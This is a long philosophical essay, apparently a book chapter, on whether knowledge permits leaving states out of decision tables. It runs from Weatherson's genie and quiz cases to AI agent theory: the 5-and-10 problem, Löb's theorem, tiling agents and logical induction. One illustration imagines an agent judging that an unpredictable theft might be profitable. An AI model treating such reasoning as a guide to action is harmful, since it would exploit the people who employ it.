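Barry is at home when he hears a musician playing in the park outside. He recognises her as Beth, one of his favourites, and gets ready to go out and watch. Then a genie appears and offers him a bet, which Weatherson sets out like this:

| | Musician is Beth | Musician is not Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | Win $10 | 1,000 years of torture |
| Decline | Status quo | Status quo |

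Barry should obviously decline. People sometimes misidentify even familiar musicians, and $10 isn't worth the risk. But before the genie appeared, Barry seemed to know that he was listening to Beth. If he knows this, he may delete the right-hand column:

| | Musician is Beth |
|---|---|
| Take the bet | Win $10 |
| Decline | Status quo |

Taking the bet is now strictly dominant. Barry should also take it under a knowledge-based decision theory, because that theory assigns the deleted column a probability of 0.

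Weatherson argues from four premises:

- Before the genie appeared, Barry knew that the musician was Beth.
- In cases like Barry's, a person may rationally take a dominant option.
- A decision table should always include what the agent knows about the outcomes and leave out any state the agent knows not to obtain.
- It is irrational for Barry to take the bet.

If Barry still knew who was playing after the genie's offer, the premises about dominance and tables would make the bet rational. Since the bet is irrational, he no longer knows. The dominance premise is modest, because it covers only simple bets that affect only the bettor. Weatherson also avoids assuming anything about what Barry knows after the offer, since he thinks quick judgements about such cases are unreliable.

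Weatherson considers three solutions. One is to deny that Barry ever knew, but a genie could offer a similar bet on almost anything, so people would then know almost nothing. Another is to keep states on the table even when the agent knows that they don't obtain, but this would leave Professor Dec without an answer to Dom. The third is that Barry did know, but the offer destroyed his knowledge. He accepts this as perhaps the "least bad" solution.

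### A safe fifty dollars

Genies and eternal torments are hard to imagine realistically, and people have many explanations for why nobody should risk them. Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, a chapter of the same 2024 book, therefore relies on a quiz with a small prize. The player sees a red sentence and a blue sentence, picks a colour, and says whether the sentence in that colour is true or false. A correct answer wins $50 and a wrong one wins nothing. Anisa's red sentence is "Two plus two equals four". Her blue sentence is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415", which she read last night in a reliable book. Her two sensible plays are:

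| | Battle in 1415 | Battle in another year |
|---|---|---|
| Red-True | $50 | $50 |
| Blue-True | $50 | $0 |

Red-True weakly dominates Blue-True. But if Anisa knows the date of the battle, she may delete the right-hand column, and then both plays pay $50. The deletion removes the only reason to prefer Red-True, whereas in Barry's case deleting a column made a terrible option dominant. Anisa picks Blue-True and wins. Weatherson thinks her choice was still irrational, because she took a risk that she could have avoided without giving anything up. He concludes that Anisa knew the date last night but doesn't know it while she is playing.

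There is a simpler explanation. If *p* is the probability that the battle took place in 1415, Blue-True has an expected value of $50*p*, which is less than $50 unless *p* is 1. So Anisa could know the date and still have a reason to prefer red. Weatherson objects that this explanation fails if the blue sentence is "Thirteen times seventeen equals two hundred and twenty one". This has a probability of 1, as all arithmetical truths do in standard probability theory, but red is still the only rational play. The objection works against a theory that treats Anisa as a perfect calculator, but it is weaker against someone who says she should allow for the chance that she multiplied wrongly.

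One could also require Anisa to be certain of a claim, not merely know it, before she deletes a column. Weatherson replies that she isn't certain of the rules of the game either. Hosts make mistakes, and some don't pay. If certainty were required, she couldn't assume that even Red-True would win $50. But she can compare the two plays without being certain of that. A host who refuses to pay will cost her the same whichever colour she picks, so red is still the better play despite the usual doubts about the game.

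### Why odds matter more than stakes

Interest-relativity is the view that whether someone knows something can depend on the choices or questions they face. On Weatherson's version, a person knows *p* only if taking *p* for granted would not change the rational answer to any question she is interested in. Barry is interested in whether to take the bet. The rational answer is no, but it would be yes if he took it for granted that the musician was Beth, so on this view he doesn't know that the musician was Beth.

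For a choice between a safe option and a risky one, Weatherson uses the probability threshold for an omitted state, written as odds, as a condition on knowledge. If the risky option gains *G* over the safe one when *p* is true and loses *L* when *p* is false, an agent who maximises expected value should take the risk only if

Pr(*p*) / (1 − Pr(*p*)) > *L* / *G*.

If the odds in favour of *p* are too short, the agent shouldn't take the risk and doesn't know *p*.

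The ratio grows when *G* is small as well as when *L* is large. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley had earlier tied the loss of knowledge to high stakes, which in these simple choices means a large *L*. Weatherson (2011), in *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, gives an example with a small *G*. Zeno is walking to a bookshop. He is right about where it is, but his evidence justifies a credence of no more than 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If he is wrong, he will have to walk around for a few minutes. When the only way to check is to pay $1 for directory assistance, he sensibly keeps walking, and Weatherson says that he knows where the shop is. Then Zeno gets a phone with a map. Now he gains only a few seconds of undistracted strolling if he doesn't check, and he stands to lose at least twenty times as much. So he should check, and he no longer knows where the shop is, although nothing more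 is at stake than before.

Anisa's game is an extreme case because Blue-True gains nothing over Red-True, so *G* is 0 and no odds are long enough. Even if the blue sentence had stated her own name, she would not have known it while playing unless she was as sure of it as she was that two and two make four.

Gillian Russell and John Doris object that on such a view people can gain knowledge by not caring or by being rich. A billionaire who would hardly notice losing a bet could know something that a poorer person with the same evidence doesn't. Weatherson answers that the billionaire's knowledge comes from the evidence, and that wealth only removes an obstacle. He compares this with misleading newspaper reports that a dictator is still alive, which might prevent a keen follower of politics from knowing that the dictator is dead, but not somebody who never reads about politics. The comparison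 is imperfect because the reader's indifference makes her less likely to come across the reports and be misled, whereas Zeno is equally likely to be right about the bookshop whichever phone he owns.

### Brown's bets

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that it is not always appropriate to rely on something one knows. Her example is Liz, who knows that she was born in England. Liz would be irrational to accept a bet that wins her £1 if she was born there and loses her home if she wasn't. She would also be irrational to accept one that wins a minute fraction of a penny or loses £3. Kim, in *Knowledge, reasoning, and deliberation*, calls the second bet "the horrible bet" and sets the figures at a millionth of a penny and $3, which makes the loss 300 million times the gain.

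On Weatherson's view, Liz doesn't know where she was born while she considers this bet. Most people would find it more natural to say that she does know and that the bet is bad anyway. Brown adds that defenders of interest-relativity can't dismiss such cases by saying that the bet destroys Liz's knowledge if their argument for interest-relativity relies on the principle that knowledge is enough. They need independent support for that principle. Weatherson offers some from the reasoning of the ice-cream truck drivers, but a driver who is mistaken loses only one sale.

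Brown proposes that whether someone knows a claim doesn't change with the decision they face, but how well placed they must be to rely on it does. Two people may both know that a film starts at seven, one from the printed listings and the other from the listings and a call to the cinema. The second is in a better position, and some decisions may require it. On this proposal, Barry still knows that the musician is Beth but isn't well enough placed to delete the other column. Brown therefore rejects Knowledge Allows Exclusion, and also rejects the knowledge requirement because Brown thinks that less than knowledge is sometimes enough.

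She supports it with ordinary conversations as well as bets. In one, a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning checks the notes before removing his left kidney. A student asks whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, given how bad it would be to remove the wrong one.

Weatherson replied in 2011 that the surgeon may have duties besides maximising expected value. Suppose that removing the correct kidney is worth 1, checking first reduces that value by a trivial amount ε, and operating without checking breaks a duty, which reduces it by Δ. If she knows that the left kidney is diseased, operating at once is worth 1 − Δ and checking first is worth 1 − ε. So if Δ is larger than ε, she should check, even though her table has only one column, the one in which she is right. This explains the nurse's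 remark without denying that the surgeon knows. But it doesn't help with Liz, who has no patient or special duties but is still offered a bad bet.

### Which view is stranger?

If Barry loses his knowledge when the genie makes the offer, he presumably regains it when the genie withdraws it. Weatherson admits that this is counterintuitive, and that Anisa would sound odd if she said during the game that she had known the date that morning, since her evidence was no better then. Contextualists, who think that the standard for applying the word "know" varies with the speaker's situation, can explain the oddness by saying that her remark is false. Weatherson's theory offers no comparable explanation, though he isn't sure it needs one.

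Weatherson answers that stable knowledge has strange results too. Suppose Chamari refuses a bet like Barry's on the date of Agincourt. If she still knows the date after being offered the bet, she should be able to say it when asked. But she should also be able to explain that she refused because the battle might have been in another year. She would then be saying that the battle took place in 1415 but might not have, and most philosophers think that nobody can rationally assert this. A defender of stable knowledge could reply that Chamari knows the date, but that it would be misleading for her to state it flatly while explaining why she won't bet on it. Weatherson thinks that separating knowledge from assertion in this way makes it unclear what knowledge is for.

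Experiments haven't settled whether ordinary people think knowledge depends on what is at stake. Adam Feltz and Chris Zarpentine asked people about John, a truck driver who comes to a rickety bridge that fifteen other trucks have just crossed safely. John thinks he knows his truck will make it. When the drop was three feet, 27 per cent said he didn't know, compared with 36 per cent when it was a thousand feet. The difference was in the direction interest-relativity predicts but was not statistically significant. As Weatherson points out, the story doesn't say what John would lose by taking another route, so readers had to guess at the odds.

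The choice therefore depends partly on how much we lose by dropping Knowledge Allows Exclusion. Weatherson thinks we would then have no good account of which states a table may omit. But the probability threshold is one account, and it keeps the column in which Barry is tortured. Its weakness is that people can't put a probability on everything.

### Blackson's two drugs

In *Against Weatherson on How to Frame a Decision Problem*, Blackson (2016) describes a patient with a minor condition who can take drug A, take drug B or do nothing. Both drugs would relieve the condition equally well, and both kill people in rare cases, but drug B does so much more rarely, so she should take drug B. Blackson argues that Weatherson can't explain this. On Weatherson's view, if the patient knows that neither drug will kill her, she may delete every state in which one of them does. The two drugs then have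 the same outcomes, and she could take either. Blackson accepts that some rational decisions require people to omit states they know don't obtain, but he denies that they may always do so.

Weatherson (2016), in *Reply to Blackson*, agrees that the patient should take drug B but denies that she knows drug A won't kill her. Suppose, using invented figures, that relief is worth 1, death −1,000,000 and doing nothing 0, and that drug A kills one patient in ten million and drug B one in a billion. Drug A then has an expected value of about 0.9 and drug B about 0.999. If the patient took it for granted that drug A was safe for her, its value would rise to 1 and she would choose it over drug B. Since this changes her choice, she doesn't know that drug A is safe. Taking it for granted that drug B was safe would leave her choice of drug B unchanged, so the condition allows her to know that.

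Blackson anticipates this reply and asks what happens if drug B doesn't exist. Drug A is then the best option whether or not it is assumed to be safe, so Weatherson could say that the patient knows she will survive it. It seems strange that she should lose this knowledge because a second drug is available. Weatherson answers that when drug A is the only option, she accepts a tiny risk in return for relief, but when drug B would give the same relief at a smaller risk, taking drug A adds risk for no benefit.

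Weatherson then varies the case. The patient learns that drug A kills only people with a certain blood type, which isn't hers, while nobody has found a similar marker for drug B. She says that now she knows drug A won't kill her, she will take it. Her answer sounds right, but according to Blackson she already knew that drug A wouldn't kill her. Weatherson claims that only interest-relativity can explain why her answer makes sense.

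The reply succeeds as a defence, because Blackson's example refutes Weatherson's principle only if the patient knows that drug A is safe, and Weatherson has a consistent account on which she doesn't. It is weaker as an argument for that account. On Brown's view, learning her blood type moves the patient from a position good enough for knowledge to one good enough for this decision. The patient could just as well have said that now she is sure, as people in Brown's examples do. Weatherson's account also implies that someone who has taken drug A every week for years stops knowing it is safe for her on the day her pharmacy begins to stock drug B, which would surprise her.

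### Kim's principle about premises

Kim defends a narrower principle: if you know something, you are justified in using it as a premise in reasoning. He limits it to deductive reasoning within a single deliberation. A premise about Liz's birthplace doesn't justify a bet by itself, so he asks what the rest of her argument would be:

- I was born in England.
- If I was born in England, then I am permitted to accept the bet.
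- So I am permitted to accept the bet.

The argument is valid and whatever Liz knows is true, so if she knew both premises, the conclusion would be true. Brown's counterexample requires Liz to know the premises of an argument like this while its conclusion is false, which is impossible. So if Liz may not accept the bet, there is at least one premise she does not know. Kim thinks that in some bets of this kind she knows the conditional premise, and concludes that she does not know where she was born. He calls his principle and the view that practical matters affect knowledge a "package deal".

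He considers instead denying that Liz ever knows the conditional premise, but can't think of a plausible account of rational choice that would support this. Yet the conditional seems the weaker premise. Liz was born in England. If she isn't permitted to accept the bet, the conditional has a true first part and a false second part, so on the usual logical reading it is false and nobody can know it. The conditional could instead mean that accepting has the higher expected value on the assumption that she was born in England. It is then true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the best option on an assumption may not be the best without it. On either reading, Liz can know where she was born and refuse the bet.

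The matching premise for a table would be "If this table is accurate, I am permitted to take the dominant option." Alice's roulette case shows that this is false, because her table was accurate and she still shouldn't have bet. Weatherson needs a different premise, "If I know that this table is accurate, I am permitted to take the dominant option." Barry's case puts that premise in doubt, so the logic of deduction can't settle whether it is true.

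Kim's other restriction, to a single deliberation, is a response to an example by Keith DeRose. Jane is walking to an office to sign up for free life insurance for the coming year. A friend phones and asks where she will be next year, and she says that she will be back at work. When she answers, she seems to know that she will survive the year, but not when she arranges the insurance. Kim says that whether she knows this depends on the question she is deliberating about, not on everything she is doing. During the call she is only deciding what to say, so on Kim's view she does know that she will survive.

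Baron Reed describes someone who has to decide, in two cases at once, whether to answer the same question about Roman history. In one, a correct answer earns a jelly bean and a wrong one brings a very painful electric shock. In the other, a correct answer earns $1,000 and a wrong one brings a mild slap on the wrist. Kim puts both decisions on one table, on which the best plan is to answer for the $1,000 and stay silent for the jelly bean. If the person knew the answer, she could delete the column in which it is wrong, and answering both times would dominate. Since that isn't the best plan, she doesn't know the answer, but she should still give it for the $1,000 because the risk is small.

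### Looking at the stakes first

Reed objects that if knowledge depends on what we may do, we find out what we know only after we have decided how to act. Kim replies that maximising expected value makes an action correct, while knowledge justifies the simplified reasoning that people with limited time use to choose one. But an agent who wants to save time needs a quick way to tell when the simplified reasoning is allowed.

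On Ragnar's usual evidence, the odds against an ice storm that his app doesn't show are about 2,000 to 1, and odds of 98 to 1 are enough to justify taking the lift. He may therefore know that there is no ice, delete the ice storm column and take the lift as the dominant option. But if his colleague's tyres are bald, and the lift would be 10,000 points worse than the bus in an ice storm, he needs much higher odds. The lift is at most 2 points better than the bus in any other weather, so he needs odds of at least 5,000 to 1. His evidence falls short of that, so he no longer knows that there is no ice, even though his app and the weather are the same in both cases. He therefore has to check the payoffs in the ice storm column to find out whether he may delete it.

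Luc had the same problem with the Bayesian rule, because he could apply it only by working out his decision with the column included. If knowledge shifts with the odds, the knowledge requirement loses much of its advantage over that rule as a method of deliberation. A glance is often enough, as when Barry notices a thousand years of torture without doing any arithmetic, but Zeno has to compare a few minutes of walking with a few seconds of looking at a map.

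Weatherson also says that if Barry merely began to wonder whether such a bet would be rational, he would stop knowing that the musician was Beth, even if no genie were present. So an agent that tested its table by imagining extreme bets on each cell would lose knowledge of cells it could otherwise have relied on.

An agent can also lose knowledge of cells whose accuracy doesn't seem to matter. In an example by Ram Neta, Kate's life depends on reaching Main Street by noon. At a corner she sees two equally clear signs, one for Main Street and one for State Street, and she doesn't care whether she is on State Street. Kim and Weatherson both conclude that she knows neither that she is on Main Street nor that she is on State Street, because she has the same grounds for both beliefs. An agent that fills in its whole table from one source could be in Kate's position whenever a single cell matters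 enough.

Ragnar can at least inspect the ice storm column, because he has thought of ice storms. To know that his list of states is complete, he would need the chance that he has left one out to be low enough, given the worst loss he could suffer in such a state. But if he has never heard of black ice, his table has no column showing how much he could lose from it.

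## Can an agent prove its own outcome table before it acts?

On the strictest reading of the knowledge requirement, an agent may list an outcome for an option only if it has proved that the option leads to that outcome. Ragnar could never do this. To prove that the lift is worth 4 in the rain, he would need premises about the traffic, the tyres and his colleague's driving, and the proof would be no more reliable than those premises. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about machines that act only on proofs. They must assume probabilities for what they observe and for the reliability of their memory, so their proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

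A computer program is in a better position to prove its outcome table if its environment is also a program and it can read the source code of both. It then has no doubtful premises and can't overlook a state. But it may still prove a table that leads it to choose the worse option. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice this problem, and much of the later work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents.

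### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Write A for the bill it takes and U for the amount it receives. The environment's program pays $10 if A = 10 and $5 if A = 5. The agent's program can refer to both programs, including itself, and it spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form

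(A = 5 → U = *x*) and (A = 10 → U = *y*),

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks like a sensible program that will find no such proof and take the $10. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, because it can prove the following sentence, P:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

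The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and it takes the $5. So A = 5.
3. The environment pays $5 when A = 5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
4. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false. In standard logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true.
5. Both parts of P are therefore true. So if P is provable, P is true.
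6. Steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use the broader term "spurious counterfactual" for any unfounded claim that an option would turn out badly. An agent that accepts such a claim avoids the option and never sees what it leads to, so the claim can go uncorrected.

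### Löb's theorem

The first six steps show only that P would be true if it were provable. The logician Martin Löb published the theorem that closes the gap in 1955. It applies to any proof system that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs, as ordinary arithmetic is. If such a system can prove that P is true if provable, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P.

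The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. The system can prove that L is equivalent to □L → P, or "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too. The system can also prove □L, by checking the proof of L, and these two results give it P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and the system can prove this implication. Now assume that the system can also prove □P → P. Then it can prove □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and therefore P is too.

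In Löb's theorem, "provable" means that a proof exists, but an agent finds only the proofs that its search has time to reach. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, suggests that the five-and-ten argument blurs this distinction. The objection is fair for a short search, since an agent that stops too soon takes the $10. For longer searches, the argument needs a result like the one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), which proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

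Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would try short proofs first and take whichever bill the first proof favoured. It would take the $10, since the true payouts follow from the environment's program in a few steps. But the true payouts don't always have the shorter proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev imagines an environment that does a long calculation before it pays the $10. A proof of the real payout has to work through that calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it because it concerns a payment that the agent never collects.

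Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of $0, a spurious proof might lead the agent to take the $5, which would be the right choice. The agent would be right by luck, like Ragnar with his stuck weather app, because it could have found much the same proof if the calculation had ended in $10.

### The proof and the cell

The agent has proved this table:

| | Outcome |
|---|---|
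| Take the $5 | $5 |
| Take the $10 | $0 |

Alice's two-row table at the roulette wheel was also true but misleading, and Weatherson explained this by saying that she didn't know it was true. That explanation doesn't work here, because the agent has a valid proof from true premises, which is as good a way as any to come to know something. If the cells mean no more than the two if-then sentences, the agent knows that its table is accurate, and taking the $5 is better in the only column. But the agent would have received $10 by taking the other bill.

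So the cell for taking the $10 should give what the agent would receive if it took the $10, which is $10 even if it takes the $5. The conditional "A = 10 → U = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000" is true for the same reason, and so is "A = 10 → U = 10", which also follows directly from the environment's program. Once the agent can prove that it will take the $5, it can prove all three, so these conditionals don't determine the single outcome that a cell needs. Lewis's dependency hypotheses have the right content, because they describe how outcomes depend on what the agent does.

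An agent can prove an if-then sentence about an option it won't take without learning anything about that option, so the knowledge requirement has to concern claims about what would happen if the agent took it.

Probabilities don't avoid the problem. The probability of receiving nothing given that the agent takes the $10 is

P(U = 0 | A = 10) = P(U = 0 and A = 10) / P(A = 10).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, this is 0/0, which is undefined. Ragnar avoids this problem because he can work out what the bus is worth without assuming anything about whether he will catch it. Demski and Garrabrant say that people seem to take the $10 without difficulty even when they know in advance that they will. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a good formal account of how an agent inside its environment should evaluate the options it rejects, not to predict that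 advanced AI systems will pass up money.

### Four repairs

Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a 2013 MIRI workshop, observes that the problem arises only when an agent compares options. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving "if I take this action, I get at least $7." When it takes the action, the "if" part is true, so the sentence can't be true merely because that part is false. If the agent's proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent will never take the $5. But this agent can't reason from dominance, because dominance compares options. Fallenstein shows that even a small amount of comparison brings the problem back. An agent that takes the $10 unless it can prove that something else is better might prove that taking the $10 would bring it $1, and so take the $5.

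Another repair has the agent defy proofs about its own behaviour, which Slepnev calls playing chicken. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take a certain option, and if it finds one, it takes that option. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. This rules out the spurious proof that A = 10 → U = 0. The agent can already prove from the environment's program that A = 10 → U = 10, so it could combine the two to prove that it won't take the $10, and it would then take the $10. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) concludes that an agent must be willing to defy such proofs to avoid spurious ones.

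To be sure that no such proof exists, the agent would have to search through infinitely many proofs. Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. A forum post that works through his proofs, *Formulas of Arithmetic That Behave Like Decision Agents*, notes that such agents are generally uncomputable and don't reason under uncertainty.

Defiance also leads to the troll bridge problem. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or turn back, which is worth 0. A troll will destroy the bridge, which is worth -10 to the agent, only if the agent crosses because it has found a proof that it won't cross. No such proof exists in a sound system, so the bridge is safe. But suppose the agent could prove that the bridge will collapse if it crosses. Then it would cross only if its rule of defiance made it do so, and the troll would destroy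 the bridge. So if "crossing leads to collapse" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and the agent turns back from a safe bridge.

One could instead make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, so that no option has a probability of 0. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a defined probability can still be a bad one. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then be insane, and much else would go wrong. The right path therefore looks terrible in the table, but only because its cell describes a damaged agent taking it.

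An agent that occasionally chose at random, at moments it couldn't predict, would at least get real experience of each option. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an unpredictable act can have different consequences from a settled habit. For example, suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might not hold it against the agent. If the agent concluded that stealing was profitable and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would see the policy in the code and reject the agent.

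The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes another repair, in which the agent imagines an altered copy of itself for each option. When this decision comes up, each copy takes its assigned option without deliberating, and the agent tries to prove which copy does best. One copy does take the $10, so the sentence about its payout isn't true by default. Of the four repairs, this is the closest to what an outcome table needs, and it resembles Pearl's use of "do" to mark a deliberate act. But it doesn't settle which parts of the world to alter. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by running the agent's program, changing only the agent leaves the money where it is and favours taking both boxes, while changing the predictor's version as well favours taking one.

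Demski and Garrabrant see a deeper difficulty, which is that an agent inside the world can't observe the boundary between itself and the rest of the world. Someone describing a problem from outside can replace one agent with another because they have already drawn that boundary, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work.

### Can an agent prove that its proofs are true?

An agent might hope to avoid checking every cell by proving that whatever it proves is true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered whether an agent can do this while studying agents that build other agents or rewrite their own code. They called these "tiling agents" because each one approves a successor much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles.

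Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action achieves its goal. It wants to switch on a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, but it can't foresee everything the successor will do. So it must prove, for every action, that if the successor proves the action achieves the goal, then it does. In symbols, the agent must prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ stating that an action achieves the goal, where □φ means that φ is provable from the shared axioms.

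Löb's theorem makes this impossible for a consistent system. If the system can prove □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true), it can prove φ. So it can prove that its proofs of φ are sound only when it can prove φ anyway. If it could do this for every sentence, it could prove every sentence, including false ones. When φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to them, points out that a machine trying to ensure it will reason correctly after rewriting itself can't even affirm that its present reasoning is correct.

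An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if every generation did this, each would be able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that avoid this. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. An agent can also trust its future self without good reason, as in the procrastination paradox that Demski and Garrabrant describe. If the agent has to press a button at some point, it can decide every day that it will press it later, and never press it.

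The obstacle doesn't affect the agent's individual proofs. The agent can still prove that thirteen times seventeen is 221, and know it. But it can't use its own axioms to prove that none of its proofs will ever have a false conclusion, though someone with stronger axioms may be able to prove that. The knowledge requirement demands only that an agent know its table is accurate, not that it also prove its methods sound. Weatherson would reject the extra demand, since he holds that people can use tables without knowing that they know them to be accurate.

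A version of the obstacle also arises for knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) replaces "it is provable that" with "the agent knows that" and finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves. These logics assume that an agent knows every theorem of the logic, knows ψ whenever it knows both φ and "if φ then ψ", and knows that it knows whatever it knows. Löb's proof uses the same three assumptions about provability. Knowledge also implies truth, so an agent in these logics knows, for every φ, that if it knows φ then φ is true. By Löb's reasoning, it then knows every φ, including contradictions.

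This result is serious for theorists who use these logics to model agents that reason about themselves. But the assumptions describe an ideal reasoner, and no person knows every theorem of logic. *Löb-Safe Logics* also presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. So the result rules out a particular combination of assumptions about knowledge, and an agent can still know things about the world and about itself.

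### Trusting later probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces proof with probability. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm must set its prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper calls any reasoner that meets this condition a logical inductor.

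If its axioms are consistent, a logical inductor learns to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof shorter than a given length derives a contradiction from them. This holds for any length that a program can compute, however enormous. But its probability that the axioms are consistent, with no limit on proof length, never approaches 1.

It also learns to trust its own later judgements. A shorter presentation of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), introduces this as a replacement for □φ → φ. Roughly, the idea is that

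P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*.

If the reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9, it should give φ at least about 0.9 now. This can't hold for every sentence. Let S be the sentence "my later probability for S is below 0.8". If the reasoner learns that its later probability for S is above 0.8, it can conclude that S is false and should give it a probability near 0. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem therefore gives the reasoner only approximate access to its later probabilities. The condition "above *p*" takes effect gradually as the later probability rises past *p*, which removes the sharp boundary that counterexamples like S depend on.

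An agent with this kind of self-trust could fill in its table with probabilities that it accepts may be wrong, and expect its later calculations to improve them. But the theorem describes what happens in the long run and gives poor guarantees about how long that takes, so it offers little assurance about a table the agent must use now. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* says it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow if something impossible were true. An agent that can prove it won't take the $10 needs beliefs of this kind.

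Spurious counterfactuals do return, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how one trader could cause them. With the two bills, the trader spends all its money on conditional bets that the $5 would pay $5 and the $10 would pay nothing. If it is rich enough to set the prices, the agent takes the $5. The bet on the $5 is accurate, and the bet on the $10 never counts because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Occasional random choices would expose the trader, but the agent would then face the security guard's problem.

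Work on successors has also moved from proof to probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The agent has to know what rule it will use to choose its later actions, but it doesn't have to predict those actions in detail.

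The assumptions are strong. Each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one observation and can't make the agent carry out further rewrites. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches and say that a realistic theorem would have to cover agents with limited time to compute. They start from logical induction, but a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. An updateless agent that acted on what it would have committed to at the beginning would be relying on those arbitrary probabilities.

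## How accurate must a learned world model be for its ranking of options to hold?

Unlike the agent with the two bills, most AI agents can't read their environment's source code. An agent that drives a car, works on websites or moves a robot arm usually has to learn the effects of its actions from recorded examples. The result is its world model, which it uses to fill in its outcome table. Some of the model's predictions will be wrong. But an error changes the agent's choice only if it changes which option ranks first, so an inaccurate model can still rank the options correctly.

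### Predict, compare, choose

A planning agent predicts the outcome of each candidate action and carries out the action with the best predicted outcome. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to bring its red tip to a target. For each candidate movement, the world model generates a simulated run, called a rollout, as a short video of the arm. The planner measures how far the tip ends up from the target in each video and chooses the movement that brings the tip closest.

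When an action can have several outcomes, the planner usually ranks it by its expected return, which is the total reward over the whole run, averaged using the model's probabilities. The options may also be policies, which are rules that give, for every situation, an action or probabilities for several actions.

Dominance is a special case of this comparison, since a strictly dominant option also has the higher expected return when the choice doesn't affect the states. But an option can have the higher expected return without being dominant, and a planner that compares only averages doesn't distinguish an option that is better in every state from one that is far better in some and worse in others.

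### A lead of more than twice the error

Suppose that every cell in the agent's table is within ε of the truth. Write *â*ᵢ and *b̂*ᵢ for the predicted values of options A and B in state *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the true values. In the worst case, the model overrates A by ε and underrates B by ε, so

*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ ≥ (*â*ᵢ − *b̂*ᵢ) − 2ε.

If A leads by more than 2ε in every column, the right-hand side is always positive, so A really is better in every listed state (the margin rule).

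In Ragnar's table, the lift beats the bus by 4 to 3 in the rain and by 6 to 4 in the dry. The smaller lead is 1, so the lift truly dominates as long as every cell is off by less than 0.5. If the cells could be off by 0.6, the true values in the rain might be 3.4 for the lift and 3.6 for the bus.

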